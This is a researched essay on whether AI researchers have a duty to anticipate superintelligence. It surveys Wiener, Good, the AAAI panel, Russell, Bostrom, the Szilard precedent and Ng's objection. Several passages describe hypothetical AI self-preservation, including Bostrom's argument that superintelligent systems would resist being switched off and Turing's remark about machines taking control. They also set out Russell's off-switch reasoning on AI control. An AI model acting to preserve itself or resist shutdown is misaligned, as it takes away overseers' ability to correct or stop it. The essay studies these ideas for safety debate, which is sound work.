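# Do AI researchers have a duty to anticipate superintelligence? The arguments, the evidence and the effect on the field

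## What the dispute is about and how it stood before 2014

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to build machines that can do what people do by thinking. Some AI researchers have always hoped for machines as capable as a human being, and some expect machines far more capable than that. The dispute is about whether these researchers have a duty to find out what would happen if they succeeded. It is a question in the ethics of science, close to older questions about physicists and nuclear weapons. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading AI textbook, is the best-known defender of such a duty. Others in and around the field reply that knowing how to build AI gives researchers no skill at long-range prediction, so their views about the far future should carry little weight.

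The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks, though definitions vary. People who survey AI researchers often ask instead about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the stage at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine that matched people at everything but cost more to run than a worker's wage could count as AGI but not as HLMI. HLMI does not require superintelligence, since a machine can be better than a worker without being greatly better. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. A special duty is an obligation that AI researchers have because of their role, knowledge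 or causal contribution, beyond what everyone owes.

### Three duties

People who say that researchers ought to "think about the future" may mean any of three duties. The first is to forecast when something will happen or how likely it is. The second is conditional anticipation, which means working out what would follow if someone built advanced AI, without taking a view on when or whether anyone will. The third is to warn or prepare, by telling the public and governments about a danger or by starting work on safeguards.

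A person can accept the duty of conditional anticipation and still refuse to forecast. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), did both in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He had nothing against prediction as such, and opened the article by recalling the many predictions he had made in his book *Cybernetics*. He reported that friends who worked on chess programs expected master-level play within 10 to 25 years, but he declined to make that prediction himself because he was no chess expert. He still ended the article by telling scientists to "exert the full strength of our imagination" in examining where their new powers might lead.

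Russell takes the same position about superintelligence. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he writes that nobody can predict exactly how the technology will develop or on what timeline, but that people must plan for machines that far exceed the human capacity to make decisions in the real world.

Planning still requires a little forecasting. Nobody can prepare for everything, so a decision to prepare needs at least a rough judgement that the event is not negligibly unlikely, and some idea of how many years preparation will take. Conditional anticipation needs neither, but it does require judging what a society will do with a technology, and someone who knows exactly how a learning program works may be bad at that. Criticism of researchers' forecasting record therefore weakens the case for a duty to forecast most and the case for conditional anticipation least. Much of the later dispute is about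 which of these the other side is defending.

### Turing, Wiener and Samuel

The worry is as old as the field. Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, said that at some stage we should expect the machines to take control. He was speaking on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme that put a guest's talk before a panel whose regulars included the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Michael Polanyi. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another of Turing's warnings from the same year. Even if people could keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, Turing thought, the species would "feel greatly humbled".

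How seriously Turing meant this is debatable. Gonçalves, a Turing scholar at Cambridge, suggests that Turing believed in the possibilities he described and hoped machines that learned from their own experience would help to distribute power. If so, the remark about control was only partly a warning.

Wiener's article, adapted from a lecture of December 1959 and published in *Science* the following May, was a warning without qualification. He disputed the reassurance, common at the time, that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it, and cited a checkers program at IBM. A simple game-playing program scores each possible move by fixed weights for pieces gained, mobility and the like, and plays the move with the highest score. A learning program also reviews past games and shifts the weights towards those that would have fitted the games won. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20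 hours of this, such machines could clearly beat their programmers, using tactics and even weightings that the programmers had not foreseen.

Wiener worried about machines' speed, which could make them dangerous even if they were no more intelligent than people. People might in principle be able to understand everything a machine does, but only too late to act on it. Being able to stop the machine does not help if they do not know when to stop it. He imagined a bottle factory instructed to maximise output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that had learned from war games with badly chosen rules might likewise win on points while losing the country. He concluded that where people cannot intervene in time, they should make sure beforehand that the machine's goal is what they truly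 want and not just "a colorful imitation of it". He expected more advanced machines to raise a further problem, which he knew from the history of slavery. A master wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but cannot have both completely.

Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. In the extract given in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he denied that a machine has a will and reaffirmed the maxim that Wiener had attacked. He wrote that any intentions a machine seems to show are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He argued that anyone who believed otherwise must either believe in magic or think the human will is an illusion.

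Samuel had good grounds for saying that machines have no will, but Wiener's argument doesn't require one, since his bottle factory only does precisely what its owner specified. Samuel and Wiener disagreed about those subsidiary intentions. Samuel found it reassuring that they derive from human instructions. Wiener worried that nobody could follow the derivation in time, and Samuel's reply does not address that worry. The press covered the exchange as a contest of authorities. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 newspaper page with a headline about IBM experts dismissing any threat from electronic brains.

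Samuel held his position for two decades. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In draft comments on an early paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) still wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and judged the fears largely unjustified. The draft also reviews Wiener's predictions. In the early 1950s Wiener had expected the automatic factory and doubted that computers would take over translation, dictation or record-keeping. Instead, information processing became the computer's main use, and the automatic factory was late. Samuel added that most people had made the same mistake about factories. He also granted that the gap between computer and brain had narrowed greatly, and that Wiener would have worried more had he foreseen it, but he did not change his own conclusion.

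### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing in the Second World War, made the argument that most later writers start from. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably build the equivalent of a human baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could educate this machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one, and an explosive development of science would follow. Good was also much readier than Wiener to name a year, and "for what it is worth" he guessed 1978.

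Good admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he gave odds against it. An editor of the volume added a note that some problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them. Defenders of the intelligence explosion have had to deal with that objection ever since, because someone can accept that intelligent machines are possible and still doubt that an explosion would follow.

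The famous version of the argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The argument is conditional on someone building the first machine, and it does not establish whether or when that will happen. It also leaves open how much better each machine would be than the last, which determines whether machine intelligence would grow explosively or level off.

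Later writers often quote Good's conclusion that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that they usually drop the end of the sentence, which adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". They also drop the paper's opening claim, that human survival depends on building such a machine early. If Good thought researchers had a duty here, part of it was to build the machine quickly. Leslie Pendleton, his assistant and friend for some thirty years, told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

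In 1970 Good went further and proposed an association to discuss what machine superintelligence would imply. The proposal attracted almost no notice. A report for the British government in 1973 found that no part of AI had produced the major impact its researchers had promised, and a commercial boom in the 1980s also ended badly. These repeated disappointments gave researchers little reason to ask what would happen if AI succeeded. Russell recalls that he and Peter Norvig titled the last section of their 1995 textbook "What If We Do Succeed?", and that they pointed to possible good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusion.

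### The AAAI panel of 2008-2009

The profession's first organised answer came from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society in the United States. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, convened a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 members, including Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. Their instructions combined all three duties. They were to consider the nature and timing of possible successes in AI, think through the social consequences, including a loss of human control, and discuss what researchers might do in advance. The panel was partly meant to answer outsiders. It reviewed ideas including Good's intelligence explosion and the "singularity" of the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, a point at which machine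 intelligence begins to transform the world and no one can stop it. Some panelists thought that non-experts felt an urgency that experts did not share.

*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), the chairs' summary from August 2009, records "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The group that dealt with these questions suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists were comfortable, and turning attention to shorter-term problems that people could act on.

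The panel still recommended that researchers study the possible consequences of their work. Its members agreed that it would be valuable to do more research into methods for understanding and verifying the range of behaviours of complex computer systems, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely different kinds of explosion were. Other recommendations concerned privacy, machines that can explain their reasoning, legal liability for the acts of autonomous systems, and the psychological effects of machines that display feelings they do not have.

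The panelists were willing to prepare for one threat that, as far as they knew, did not yet exist. They pictured malicious software that would learn about its victims over a long period and then act against them in secret, and they recommended starting on defences before there was evidence that anyone had built it. They treated runaway intelligence differently because they judged it too unlikely to deserve work.

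Horvitz and Selman give little by which to check it. Their report contains no vote and no probabilities, and it mentions the scientists' reasons for comfort without explaining them. They come closest to an argument when they explain why the panel met at Asilomar, in California. They chose it partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, the technique of altering genetic material in the laboratory. They admired the biologists' sense of responsibility but saw no other similarity. The biologists had faced a sudden new power and had recently halted some of their own work, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", at a pace that its own scientists openly called somewhat disappointing. The case against urgency thus relied on a forecast that the future would resemble the recent past.

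Critics have since portrayed the panel as more dismissive than it was. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quotes the sceptical passage at length, directly after describing a faction that rejects any concern about AI risk. His quotation stops just before the sentence in which the chairs call for research on verifying how complex systems behave. In Microsoft's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz later traced the study of that name, a standing project to follow the field's effects on society, back to the panel. The panel's own report remained provisional, and a book of essays on the singularity included it three years later as Horvitz and Selman's *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (2012).

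### Russell's talk and Bostrom's book

Russell writes that by 2010 many people had begun to consider that superhuman AI might be a bad thing, but that they were mostly outsiders. By 2013 he was convinced that the question belonged in the mainstream of AI research and might be the most important one facing humanity. That year he raised it at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's largest meetings, in a panel session subtitled "What if We Succeed?"

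In his slides, *The Future of AI*, Russell began with premises that most of the audience would have accepted. Researchers are trying to make intelligent systems, they hold that more intelligence is better, and they believe that they can succeed. He concluded that success would be the biggest event in human history, and "perhaps the last". He then asked what paths AI would evolve along, what the best and worst reachable outcomes were, whether researchers could affect them, whether the solutions were technical or social, and what to do now. He did not ask his panelists for a date, but he told the audience that progress was accelerating and that a roadmap might come soon. He quoted Good's sentence about the last invention without the proviso about docility. The other speakers were Henry Kautz, a recent president of AAAI, Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath, Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future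 of Humanity Institute, and Thrun, who had sat on the earlier panel.

In November 2013 Russell presented a nontechnical version of his argument to a lay audience at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London. He asked them to imagine a message from a superior alien civilisation announcing that it would arrive in thirty to fifty years, and compared the pandemonium that would follow with the feeble response to the prospect of superintelligent AI. The comparison assumes that the arrival has been announced, and sceptics about forecasting deny that we have any such notice for AI. His full argument for a special duty relies much less on the comparison.

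Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* came out in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September. Like Russell, Bostrom did not rest his case on a date. He thought human-level AI might arrive within years, later in the century or not for centuries, but that superintelligence would probably follow soon after it. He argued that almost any goal would give a superintelligent system reason to preserve itself, gather resources and resist being switched off, so people would have to solve the problem of control before the first one existed. The book opens with a fable in which sparrows go looking for an owl chick to raise as a servant. Only one asks how they will tame it, and the others answer that finding an egg will be hard enough and the taming can wait.

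Little of this was new to readers of Good and Wiener, but Bostrom treated it thoroughly, in a book from a university press. In a review for the journal *Futures*, Brundage (2015) found the book clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than earlier work, including the essay collection containing the AAAI panel's report. Bostrom's book reached the *New York Times* list of best-selling science books within weeks of publication, and by the following January AI researchers were signing an open letter on how to keep their work beneficial.

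## The case that AI researchers have a special duty

Russell has been asking "What if we succeed?" in lectures, articles and testimony since 2013, and his argument has changed little in that time. The fullest version is in Russell's *If We Succeed* (2022), an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. The field of AI aims at general-purpose systems that match or exceed people at any task people can do.
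2. Nothing known puts that aim out of reach.
3. The incentives are so large that people will go on pursuing it.
4. Success would have enormous effects, and with the present way of building AI these could include a permanent loss of human control.
5. People who are trying to bring something about ought to work out what follows if they manage it, above all when the effects could be enormous.
6. So AI researchers ought to ask what happens if they succeed, and change what they build if the answer is bad.

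Premise 1 fits the field as a whole better than it fits many individual researchers. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of AI's founders, predicted in 1957 that machines would come to handle the whole range of problems that human minds do, and general-purpose AI has been the field's declared goal ever since. But many researchers work on something narrower, such as route-finding, fraud detection or checking chip designs. Someone who has spent ten years improving spam filters may fairly say that they were never trying to build general-purpose AI.

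Premise 2 is only about possibility. Russell asks what evidence there could be that no physical arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. He does not infer that success is close, and he calls the necessary breakthroughs inherently unpredictable. He endorses a 1977 estimate by John McCarthy, another founder, that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that it would take between five and 500 years. His argument does not depend on the essay's one technical forecast, that within a decade AI would probably return from end-to-end deep learning, which trains one large neural network to do a whole task, towards systems built on logic and probability theory.

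He supports premise 3 with a calculation. If general-purpose AI gave everyone on Earth the living standard of a person at the 88th percentile in the United States, world output would rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 5%, the extra income would have a present value of $13.5 quadrillion, or $6.8 quadrillion if the technology took twenty years to phase in. The estimate is crude, but the gain is so large that precision hardly matters. Even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of gaining $13.5 quadrillion is worth more than a trillion dollars.

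Premise 4 depends on how researchers build AI. In what Russell calls the standard model, people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. People cannot state everything they care about, so a capable enough machine will pursue the wrong thing and, as in Bostrom's argument, resist being switched off. The machine in Wiener's bottle factory also pursues the wrong thing, but it is much less capable.

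Premise 5 is the moral one, and Russell states it more strongly in some places than in others. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) says only that it is "worthwhile" to study how to get the benefits of AI and avoid the pitfalls. A researcher can agree that somebody should do this without feeling obliged to help. Russell demands much more in his slides *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*. He says that the problem of control should be an intrinsic part of AI, as containment is part of fusion research, and that the field has to change the way it defines itself.

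He has also been inconsistent about how likely the danger must be. In a comment for the website Edge, which Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk reported in *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), he asked only for a convincing argument for "a more-than-infinitesimal possibility". That standard is too low to guide anyone, because a great many imaginable disasters meet it. In the slides, he requires the possibility to be "non-negligible" in the medium term. This is more sensible, but it again requires a little forecasting, as all planning does.

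### Aliens, an asteroid and a cure for cancer

Russell defends premise 5 mostly by comparison. In his slides, the message from an alien civilisation is an e-mail to the United Nations, which gets an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office. Stephen Hawking, Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek used the same idea in a 2014 article in The Independent, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, where humanity replies that it will leave the lights on.

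The joke works against complacency in general, but it gives no reason why AI researchers should do more than anyone else, because the aliens write to everybody and nobody on Earth made them. In a later talk to safety researchers, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) warned against thinking of AI this way. He called the phrase "making AI safe" a conceptual trap because it assumes that AI systems simply turn up, as if a spaceship had landed and people had to make its contents harmless. He wanted researchers to build systems that are safe from the start, which is possible only because people build AI.

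He introduced the asteroid in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, a 2019 article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. Suppose astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. Governments would start an emergency project at once rather than wait until 2068, because no one could say how long a defence would take to develop. The example shows that a distant date alone does not justify delay, although, like the alien message, it makes the threat from AI seem more certain than it is. It also shows that people can have a duty to warn of a danger they did not cause, since the astronomers must raise the alarm simply because they have the telescopes.

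Russell aims his comparison with cancer biologists at researchers who reject premise 2. In 2016 a panel writing for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which Horvitz had started, declared that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". Russell likened this to eminent cancer biologists admitting that they had never believed in a cure. He overreads the panel slightly, since it wrote about robots and said "probably". But the comparison does show that it is inconsistent to pursue human-level AI and then dismiss questions about its consequences on the ground that it is impossible. The comparison doesn't apply to researchers who never had that aim, just as it wouldn't apply to a biologist who works on pain relief.

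Russell attributes the panel's sentence to tribalism, an instinct to treat any talk of risk as an attack on AI. He had given a fuller explanation to the charity evaluator GiveWell, recorded in its notes, *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014). He said that the subject had a reputation as science fiction, that experts were defensive about it, that most of them were busy with problems that mattered sooner, and that there was no obvious framework for studying it rigorously. By 2019 he was demanding that the AI community "own the risks and work to mitigate them". Owning a risk can mean admitting that it exists, which is all the astronomers need to do, or it can mean accepting responsibility for dealing with it. To show that AI researchers have a special responsibility, Russell needs some fact about them that is not true of everyone.

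### What the duty could rest on

People who argue that AI researchers have a special duty most often point out that researchers help cause the outcome, know things others don't, can change the designs, and belong to a profession.

Causal contribution is the most obvious ground for a special duty, but it spreads the duty widely. Investors, chip designers and the executives who pay for computing power contribute to advanced AI at least as much as a typical researcher does, and if one researcher left the field the work would go on. Wiener saw the difficulty in 1948. In a passage from *Cybernetics*, reprinted in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he wrote that the people who had started the new science were in an uncomfortable moral position, because they could only hand it over to "the world of Belsen and Hiroshima". He thought that suppressing it would only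 leave it to the least responsible engineers, and that the best they could do was to make sure a large public understood where the work was heading. In his autobiography he recalled deciding to move from the greatest secrecy to the greatest publicity.

Wiener thought that contributing to a technology created a duty to warn about it. Researchers can fairly say that they keep working because others would replace them, but that is a poor excuse for keeping quiet about the dangers. The duty also doesn't depend on predicting when the harm will happen. People blame one another for harms they could have foreseen, and a chemist who dumps solvent in a river can foresee that it will contaminate wells without knowing in which year.

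The argument from knowledge is clearest for systems already in use. Dent (2018), in *Ethical Considerations for AI Researchers*, argues that the officials who buy predictive software generally cannot assess its assumptions, so the responsibility falls on those who can. He cites two researchers who filed 42 open-records requests in 23 American states about the algorithms governments used to support decisions. Only one jurisdiction could explain its algorithms and how its software was developed. He also describes a model that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. The records showed this pattern because hospitals put such patients in intensive care, so a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered them. Somebody who understood the data could practise conditional anticipation on a small scale,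 by foreseeing this danger without predicting whether any hospital would use the model that way.

Researchers' advantage shrinks as the systems become more hypothetical. Wiener thought that science develops so slowly that fifty years of it are like a day in one person's life, and that an individual scientist can see only a small part of the process. The advantage may be limited even for present systems. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, told the US Senate that the internal workings of large language models remain a mystery. If so, part of what researchers know is how little anyone understands these models, which is still well worth telling a legislator who assumes otherwise. Researchers have no clear advantage over economists and historians in judging the effects on jobs, elections or wars, and sceptics about their foresight take this point much further.

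The ability to change designs sets AI researchers apart more clearly. For example, a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off-switch, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. Russell and his colleagues asked what happens if the machine instead tries to satisfy human preferences without knowing exactly what they are. Suppose it is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth +20 or −10 to its user. Acting at once is worth 5 on average, and shutting itself down is worth 0. If it leaves the choice to the user, the user permits the action when it is worth +20 and switches the machine off when it is worth −10. Deferring is therefore worth 10 on average, so the machine does best by leaving the switch alone. In general, Russell reports, a robot that is uncertain about human preferences never loses by letting people switch it off. My example assumes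 a user who knows what they want and acts on it, and real people often don't. Still, even if a regulator demands a machine that accepts being switched off, somebody in the field has to find out how to build it.

Conditional anticipation involves some prediction. Russell didn't need a date to do this work, but he did need to guess what kind of machine people would build. His 2019 article concerns machines with fixed objectives. Developers have since turned to large language models, which they train to imitate human writing. He told the Senate that these are worse than machines with fixed objectives, because they may absorb human goals that no one can identify. He may be right, but a researcher who had prepared only for fixed objectives would have prepared for a different kind of machine from the one developers built.

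A doctoral student also has far less power to choose designs than the chief scientist of a large company. In his 2024 talk, Russell compared AI companies to an imaginary aviation industry that breeds bigger and bigger birds instead of building aeroplanes. The regulator refuses to certify the birds because they eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean, and the breeders lobby to abolish the rules. AI companies likewise complain that no one could make a high-confidence statement about the safety of their systems, and Russell answers that they chose the technology.

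Professional role is currently the weakest basis for a special duty. Dent points to the codes of doctors and lawyers, but they owe duties to patients and clients and belong to bodies that can expel them, and AI research has no equivalent of either. A code could create duties for those who adopt it, but it could not show them why they should adopt it. Even medical oaths don't require doctors to predict what medicine will be like in thirty years. Russell's comparison with fusion doesn't depend on a code. Physicists treat containing the reaction as part of their work, not as a matter of ethics, because an uncontained reaction would be a failed experiment. By the same reasoning, control is part of the job of anyone whose machines might need controlling, which again excludes researchers who work on spam filters.

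### Rutherford and Szilard

Russell's favourite precedent comes from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a world authority on the atom, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who looked to the atom for power was "talking moonshine". The next day the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction, in which each reaction sets off more than one other. Writing for Edge, Russell cited this gap of less than twenty-four hours against people who were sure that AI posed no conceivable risk for centuries.

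Szilard did have his idea that soon after Rutherford's speech, but he knew of no element in which it would work. He needed nuclear fission, which the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered in December 1938, as the philosopher Toby Ord recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022). Russell's slides obscure this delay. They place Szilard's remark about the night when he saw that "the world was headed for grief" under 12 September 1933, but Szilard was describing an experiment of March 1939. A workable route took more than five years from Rutherford's speech, and a bomb took almost twelve.

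The history of fission itself supports Russell better. Physicists had been splitting uranium since 1934 without realising it, and Ida Noddack's suggestion that year that the nucleus might be splitting had little influence. Before 1939, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had seen that a neutron chain reaction was possible. According to Ord, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility within about a week of the news of fission coming out that January. Szilard was ready because he had already asked what would follow if someone found the right element.

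One reversal cannot show how often experts are wrong when they call something impossible. People remember Rutherford's remark because it turned out to be so wrong. It is also an awkward example for anyone who wants experts to look ahead, because Rutherford knew more about nuclei than almost anyone and still misjudged what was possible.

Szilard's foresight also achieved less than the legend suggests. Katja Grace studied the case for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she found that he had correctly predicted a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones and its possible importance in the conflict with Germany. He secretly patented the chain reaction in 1934, perhaps to hide it and perhaps to interest the military, but the patent did neither. He then persuaded colleagues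 to withhold sensitive results, until Joliot-Curie refused and published. The French team's second paper appeared in *Nature* on 22 April 1939. A week later, Ord notes, the *New York Times* was discussing fission explosions and German officials were holding a secret meeting on the subject. Grace thinks Szilard probably slowed the German project somewhat, but it fell far behind for other reasons anyway.

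Szilard also persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt in August 1939. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* credits the letter with eventually leading to the Manhattan Project, but the link is loose. Grace found no sign that the committee Roosevelt set up caused the later acceleration, and Ord describes the committee as badly run and short of money. Its head filed away a crucial British report without showing it to the scientists. The programme took off after Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working on the British project, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. US spending rose from $15 million in the first three years to $1.8 billion in the last three. To the extent that Szilard's warning had an effect, it encouraged his own side to build the bomb.

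Ord notes that, unlike AI researchers, the physicists were working on a weapon, in competing national programmes, on the brink of a world war. New technologies are not weapons in themselves, and companies may do much of the work on them. Russell had expected that difference to matter less, telling GiveWell that AI, like nuclear weapons, might lead to a race to improve and deploy the technology, with regulators struggling to keep up. Secrecy looks like a poor model for AI researchers, because one refusal was enough to defeat Szilard even though he had only a small community to persuade.

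### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, who had sat on the AAAI panel, gave the best-known version of the objection that it is too early for such work. By February 2015 he was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, and in Splinter's interview *The case against killer robots* he compared preventing evil AI to working on overpopulation on Mars. People might one day settle Mars and die of its pollution, he said, but it was not productive to work on that now. Dangerous AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and he said, "I don't know how to productively work on that." A year later, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) quoted a shorter version: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars."

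The interview raises two objections, that the problem is distant and that it may be too early for anybody to do useful work on it. The slogan includes only the first, which is the one Russell answers. He argues that the right time to start depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. He also thinks Ng's Mars analogy is wrong, because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies and governments are spending heavily on more capable AI. A closer analogy, in his view, would be shipping everyone to Mars without asking what they would breathe.

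If preparing for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) takes years, starting later raises the chance that it arrives before people are ready. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' combined forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Purely as an illustration, suppose the chance rises evenly between those dates, by two percentage points a year, and adequate preparation takes ten years. People who start in 2023 are ready in 2033, six years after 2027, so the chance that HLMI arrives before they are ready is 10 + (6 × 2) = 22%. People who start in 2033 are ready in 2043, which raises the chance to 10 + (16 × 2) = 42%.

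The result is only as reliable as its inputs, so the table changes them one at a time. Where the first date is far off, it assumes the chance rises evenly from zero in 2023.

| Assumption | Late if work starts in 2023 | Late if work starts in 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| Survey dates, ten years' preparation | 22% | 42% |
| Survey dates, five years' preparation | 12% | 32% |
| McCarthy's range, every year from 5 to 500 years after 2023 equally likely | 1% | 3% |
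| A 10% chance only by 2223 | 0.5% | 1% |
| Survey dates, but work done before 2033 counts for half | 32% | 42% |
| Survey dates, but work done before 2033 is useless | 42% | 42% |

Shorter preparation lowers both figures, but waiting still raises the chance of being late by 20 points. The forecast dates matter far more. If Ng is right that HLMI is hundreds of years away, a decade's delay adds half a point. With McCarthy's range, which suggests he had little idea of the date, it still adds two points. This is awkward for anyone who defends the duty by saying that it needs no forecasts, because the urgent version of the lead-time argument depends on a forecast by the same researchers whose foresight is in dispute. HLMI might also arrive before anyone is ready and do no great harm, so a full estimate would multiply these figures by the chance that it goes badly.

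The calculation also assumes that people choose a starting date and stick to it. They could instead wait for a sign that the technology is close, but the history of the atomic bomb suggests that the sign may come too late. Scientists discovered fission less than seven years before the bombing of Hiroshima, so people who waited for that discovery before beginning ten years of preparation would have finished more than three years after the bombing. If they had started from Szilard's idea in 1933, they would have finished nearly two years before it.

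Ng's doubt about productive work is the stronger objection, as the bottom rows show, and Russell's asteroid comparison doesn't answer it. But Ng had himself done some relevant work by 2015. In 2000 he and Russell published algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a person's goals by watching what they do. Russell's group used the idea in 2016 to formulate the games behind the off-switch result. So there was useful work to do in 2015, though it is less clear whether it was useful enough. In 2024 Russell reported that a program built on these games was helping players in the building game Minecraft, but he admitted that the approach was still some distance from replacing ChatGPT. The row in which early work counts for half may be about right.

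Russell told the Senate that it was far better to prepare now and have time to spare than to prepare too late. Whether he was right depends on what other work researchers would have to give up, and Ng thought the displacement of workers was a bigger worry than distant risks. But a start would have taken very little of researchers' time. In 2014 Russell told GiveWell that the best way to create a technical framework for the subject might be to send about a dozen researchers on a retreat for a week or two. Even half a percentage point of risk would justify that much work.

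### Researchers and society

Another objection is that somebody should think about the consequences, but it shouldn't be the researchers. On this view, researchers make discoveries, and society decides what to do with them through its governments, courts and markets. This division has advantages, because researchers have no mandate to choose the risks that other people run, and many stand to gain from the choice. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, accepted part of this view when he called all technologies "inherently neutral". He nevertheless made an AI ethics board a condition of selling DeepMind to Google, according to Splinter.

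Russell's reply is implicit in premise 4. A neutral tool does harm when somebody uses it badly, but the danger he describes comes from a well-meaning user who gives a machine an objective that leaves something out. Rules about use cannot prevent that if the fault is in the design. The objection still largely holds for deliberate misuse, which academic researchers cannot prevent through foresight. Russell admits he is less hopeful about stopping a "Dr. Evil" who removes the safeguards on purpose, and compares the problem to malware, which nobody has solved.

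Governments also need guidance from researchers. Russell wants the research community to agree first on what a beneficial system would look like, so that policy-makers have some idea which rules would make sense. The agencies that could not explain their own algorithms to Dent's two researchers are an example of government by officials who don't understand the technology. Russell's slides cite a more successful case, the Asilomar biologists who restricted their own experiments, to answer the claim that nobody can control research. Federal oversight of related work came later, so society took over a job the researchers had begun.

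He has come to want a larger role for government. In his 2014 comment, which FHI, Bostrom's institute at Oxford, quoted with approval, he wrote that nobody in the field was calling for the regulation of basic research, and that such regulation seemed infeasible and misdirected. He wanted the field to change its own goals. By 2023 he was asking the Senate to require developers to show regulators that their systems were safe before release, as makers of medicines and aircraft must. The two positions are compatible, since one concerns research and the other products. But under the later proposal a government would decide whether a system could be released, and it would have to rely on developers who had worked out in advance how their systems could fail. The proposal would not require this of an academic who publishes a method that a company builds into its product ten years later.

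## The case that their expertise does not reach that far

A developer who has to show a regulator that a system is safe must first foresee how it could fail. Sceptics doubt that technical skill gives researchers this foresight, at least when the question is about superintelligence and not next year's product. They can doubt this without thinking researchers careless or dishonest, because people with excellent judgement in one task are often no better than amateurs in a related one, for reasons psychologists understand fairly well.

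### When experts predict well

By the early 1990s psychologists disagreed about how good experts were. Researchers who studied decisions repeatedly found that experts made errors, while researchers who studied thinking found experts superior to novices in nearly every respect. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that both groups were right about the people they had observed. The decision researchers had mostly observed people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and the others had observed people in stable fields such as physics. He thought that knowledge, temperament, skill and strategy all matter, but that the task matters too, because no one can become good at some tasks. He found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and chess masters, but stockbrokers, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts performed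 poorly despite their experience.

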